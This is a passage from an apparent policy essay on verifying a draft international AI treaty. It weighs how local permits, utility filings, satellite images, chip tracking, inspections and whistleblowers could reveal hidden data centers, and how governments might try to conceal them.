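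Large data centers are easier to spot in satellite images than small ones, mostly because of their cooling. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look odd next to a small building. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip cluster fits in a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold is based on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

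The table compares clusters of different sizes. The power figures assume H100 chips at about 1.2 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, and the training times come from the draft treaty. The last column is a judgment based on the American cases.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Likely local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 hours | Rezoning, grid requests, air permits |
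| 10,000 | 12 MW | 28 hours | Building permit, utility files, perhaps a generator permit |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | Perhaps a permit for electrical work or cooling |
| 100 | 120 kW | 4 months | Probably none |
| 16 | 19 kW | 2 years | None |

Local records therefore cover only the top of the range that the draft treaty would regulate. They fit the proposal by Baker and colleagues better, since it starts at thousands of chips.

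A search for large sites could begin with a list of big electricity users from utility filings. Analysts would cross off every site in the treaty register, then use permits to explain as many of the others as possible. They would check the remaining sites on satellite images and request inspections of the few that still looked suspicious.

Local records may help most with the second step. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a constant load of 10 MW could belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant, a cryptocurrency mine or a large hospital. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center. Inspectors could use air permits to rule out many factories without a visit, because a working smelter emits pollutants that a data center doesn't.

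Clearing innocent sites matters because the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections per country per year. If a country had 200 sites with unexplained loads, inspecting them all would take ten years. Each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection in its own territory. A public grid request for 100 MW at an undeclared address would make a refusal harder to defend, since other governments could read the request themselves.

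| Verification method | What local records could add |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | A check on addresses and owners |
| Counting chips at a declared site | A rough idea of how many chips the building can power |
| Rerunning work, network taps, sensors | Almost nothing |
| Satellite images | Where to look, and what a building is supposed to be |
| Power monitoring | Names and locations of large electricity users |
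| Challenge inspections | Evidence to justify a request |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Names of contractors and officials who know the site |

Baker and colleagues treat open sources and satellite images only as supplements to their six layers, because a determined government can evade them. That is reasonable, but evasion can create other risks of exposure. For example, a government that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it, and that company's staff could reveal it.

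It is also unclear whether underwater sites could be large enough to train the most capable models, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). These sites would have no neighbors to complain about noise, but they would still need power.

### Small sites that work together

A government that wanted to cheat could split its chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s in 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Even if splitting the work made the training run 30 percent more expensive, a national government could afford it.

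Better chips make this problem worse. A 10 MW site is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect today. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI expects for Google's 2028 building in Omaha, a site that size would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a banned training run in under six hours.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to a declared building. This approach works less well for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips had a known owner. They expect further work to trace many of the others, but that would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for several very large hidden clusters.

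If an agreement controls new chips, inspectors mostly need to search for hidden sites once, when it begins. Old local records could be especially valuable then. A company that filed for a grid connection in 2025 had no reason to hide the site from treaty inspectors, because there were none yet, though it had reasons to hide its name from neighbors and competitors. Many people may also have copies of the filing, which makes it hard to alter later. States that seal permits today are removing evidence that a future agreement could have started from.

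A treaty might also restrict research, since better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Local records would do little to help verify those restrictions, because a small group of researchers with ordinary computers would not need a rezoning vote. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, some aimed at covert projects.

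### Wrong and outdated records

Local records often don't match what is built. Amazon's first grid request near New Carlisle was for 1,500 MW, but a year later the request was for 1,100 MW. Many projects with complete paperwork never get built, so an inspector who trusted every filing would look for data centers that don't exist.

Such errors waste time, but a satellite image can usually correct them. Records that leave something out are more dangerous. A verifier who took the lack of permits as proof that nothing was there would have missed xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven.

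A verifier should treat a local record as a reason to investigate, but give much less weight to the absence of one. It should also compare records that different people made for different reasons. A government could tell a county clerk to change a deed, but it would also have to alter or suppress the utility's filings, the contractor's invoices and a neighbor's drone footage. Keeping them consistent would be difficult, and each additional person involved could expose the deception.

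### When only one side is open

American counties publish far more about data centers than Chinese counties do, though a useful notice occasionally appears about a Chinese site such as Huawei's at Horinger. An American official could reasonably object that open records help China check on the United States and give the United States little in return.

But openness mainly reassures whoever reads the records. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has a hidden campus, and that American records would expose such a campus four times out of five. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent:

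(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 0.048

If American analysts had the same suspicion about China but thought Chinese records would expose a hidden campus only one time in ten, they would still put the chance that one exists at about 18 percent after finding nothing. These invented numbers illustrate how one country's records can reassure its rival even when the rival publishes very little.

That reassurance would benefit the United States, because China has less reason to start a secret project of its own if it worries less about an American one. American officials would still need inspections and intelligence to learn what China was doing, so one-sided openness can make an agreement easier to keep but doesn't let both sides verify it.

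Local records can help China verify an AI agreement only if Chinese analysts believe that a secret American project would leave public records. West Virginia's confidential notices make that harder to believe, and so would a large program on military land. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because verification there could be much harder. Building on a base would therefore improve security but make diplomacy more difficult.

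The United States would also keep plenty to bargain with, since it could offer access to its chip counts and workloads in exchange for access to Chinese sites.

Sharing locations with a rival also has precedent. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could help an enemy choose targets.

American law can reach some data centers abroad because American companies operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public data on 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. Congress could require those companies to declare their foreign sites, even where the host country publishes little. This would also address a likely Chinese worry that American companies might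 move forbidden work to a friendly country. The requirement would not cover sites that Chinese companies run in China.

### How nuclear inspectors use outside information

Nuclear inspectors have a similar pair of tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities and also looks for undeclared activity. At declared sites it relies on its own inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras. It has depended more on outside information to find undeclared activity. According to Scher and colleagues, governments gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Baker and colleagues add that the agency has often learned of violations from national governments rather than through its own work.

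IAEA inspectors also compare a facility's plans with the actual building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. For a data center, inspectors could compare the plans that a company declared under a treaty with those it gave the county's building department. A room that appeared in only one set would need an explanation. The county could show its set to inspectors without publishing it.

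START I, an American-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, used a similar division. The two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement and didn't release the diagrams to the public. Under an AI agreement, governments could publish the locations of large sites and share the diagrams only with each other.

But chips are harder to control than nuclear material. They give off no radiation and look much like other computer equipment from a distance. A company can put them in almost any room with enough power and cooling, so a correct floor plan proves less about a data center than about an enrichment plant. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, most with few or no AI chips. The IAEA's experience supports using outside information to decide where to inspect, but it doesn't show that the same number of inspectors could cover AI.

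### Help and resistance from host communities

People who live near data centers or build them could help inspectors. Neighbors in Southaven noticed the noise from xAI's turbines, and construction workers often know about a project long before the public does. The draft treaty would protect AI company staff, public officials, contractors and suppliers who report violations, and would offer them asylum if needed.

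The treaty would also void any part of an NDA that blocks such a report. A local official who had signed an NDA like the one in Beaver Dam could then tell inspectors about a concealed cluster. The protection covers only suspected treaty violations, so the official still couldn't tell residents about an ordinary project.

Reports from neighbors would need careful checking. Most people can't tell an AI data center from any other kind, and someone who wants a nearby site closed has a motive to report it. With only 20 challenge inspections a year, a few false alarms could use up a noticeable share of them.

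A county probably couldn't keep treaty inspectors out, because Congress could pass a law making American companies comply with an AI treaty, as it did in 1998 for the treaty against chemical weapons. Communities might have more power over where the chips go. The draft treaty would let clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if inspectors can monitor them, but would move the chips from clusters of fewer than 1,000 into shared, monitored buildings, some of which might not exist yet.

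The treaty would give countries 120 days to bring their clusters into declared facilities, but rezoning alone can take a year or more, and many American counties have restrictions in force. The federal government could use spare room in existing data centers or override local rules, though an override would probably anger many of the people whose help inspectors might later want.

Residents near a declared site would have another reason to object, because the draft treaty allows countries, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware by military force to stop someone from building superintelligence. The treaty doesn't require data centers to be far from towns, partly because Scher and colleagues think a site could usually be shut down without much other damage. After Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, neighbors might still worry about being harmed in a strike.

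### Asking the chips where they are

Chips could also report their own locations without help from a county or utility. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has traveled there and back, so the chip can't be more than about 100 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

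The method depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who extracted it could put a decoy in an approved data center to respond in place of the real chip, which could then be used elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a capable government. They estimated in 2024 that a secure system would take two to four years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such security mechanisms.

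A faster option is to attach a small secure processor to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Installing the processors would require physical access, so inspectors would first have to find the chips. Permits and grid filings could help them find large clusters, while sales records would be more useful for finding small ones.

Local records could also help inspectors find chips that location checks can't pinpoint. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't respond to a check, and a response places a chip only within a wide area. If thousands of registered chips stopped responding, inspectors would know which chips were missing but not where they were. They could start by looking at new grid connections and recent building permits near the chips' last known location.
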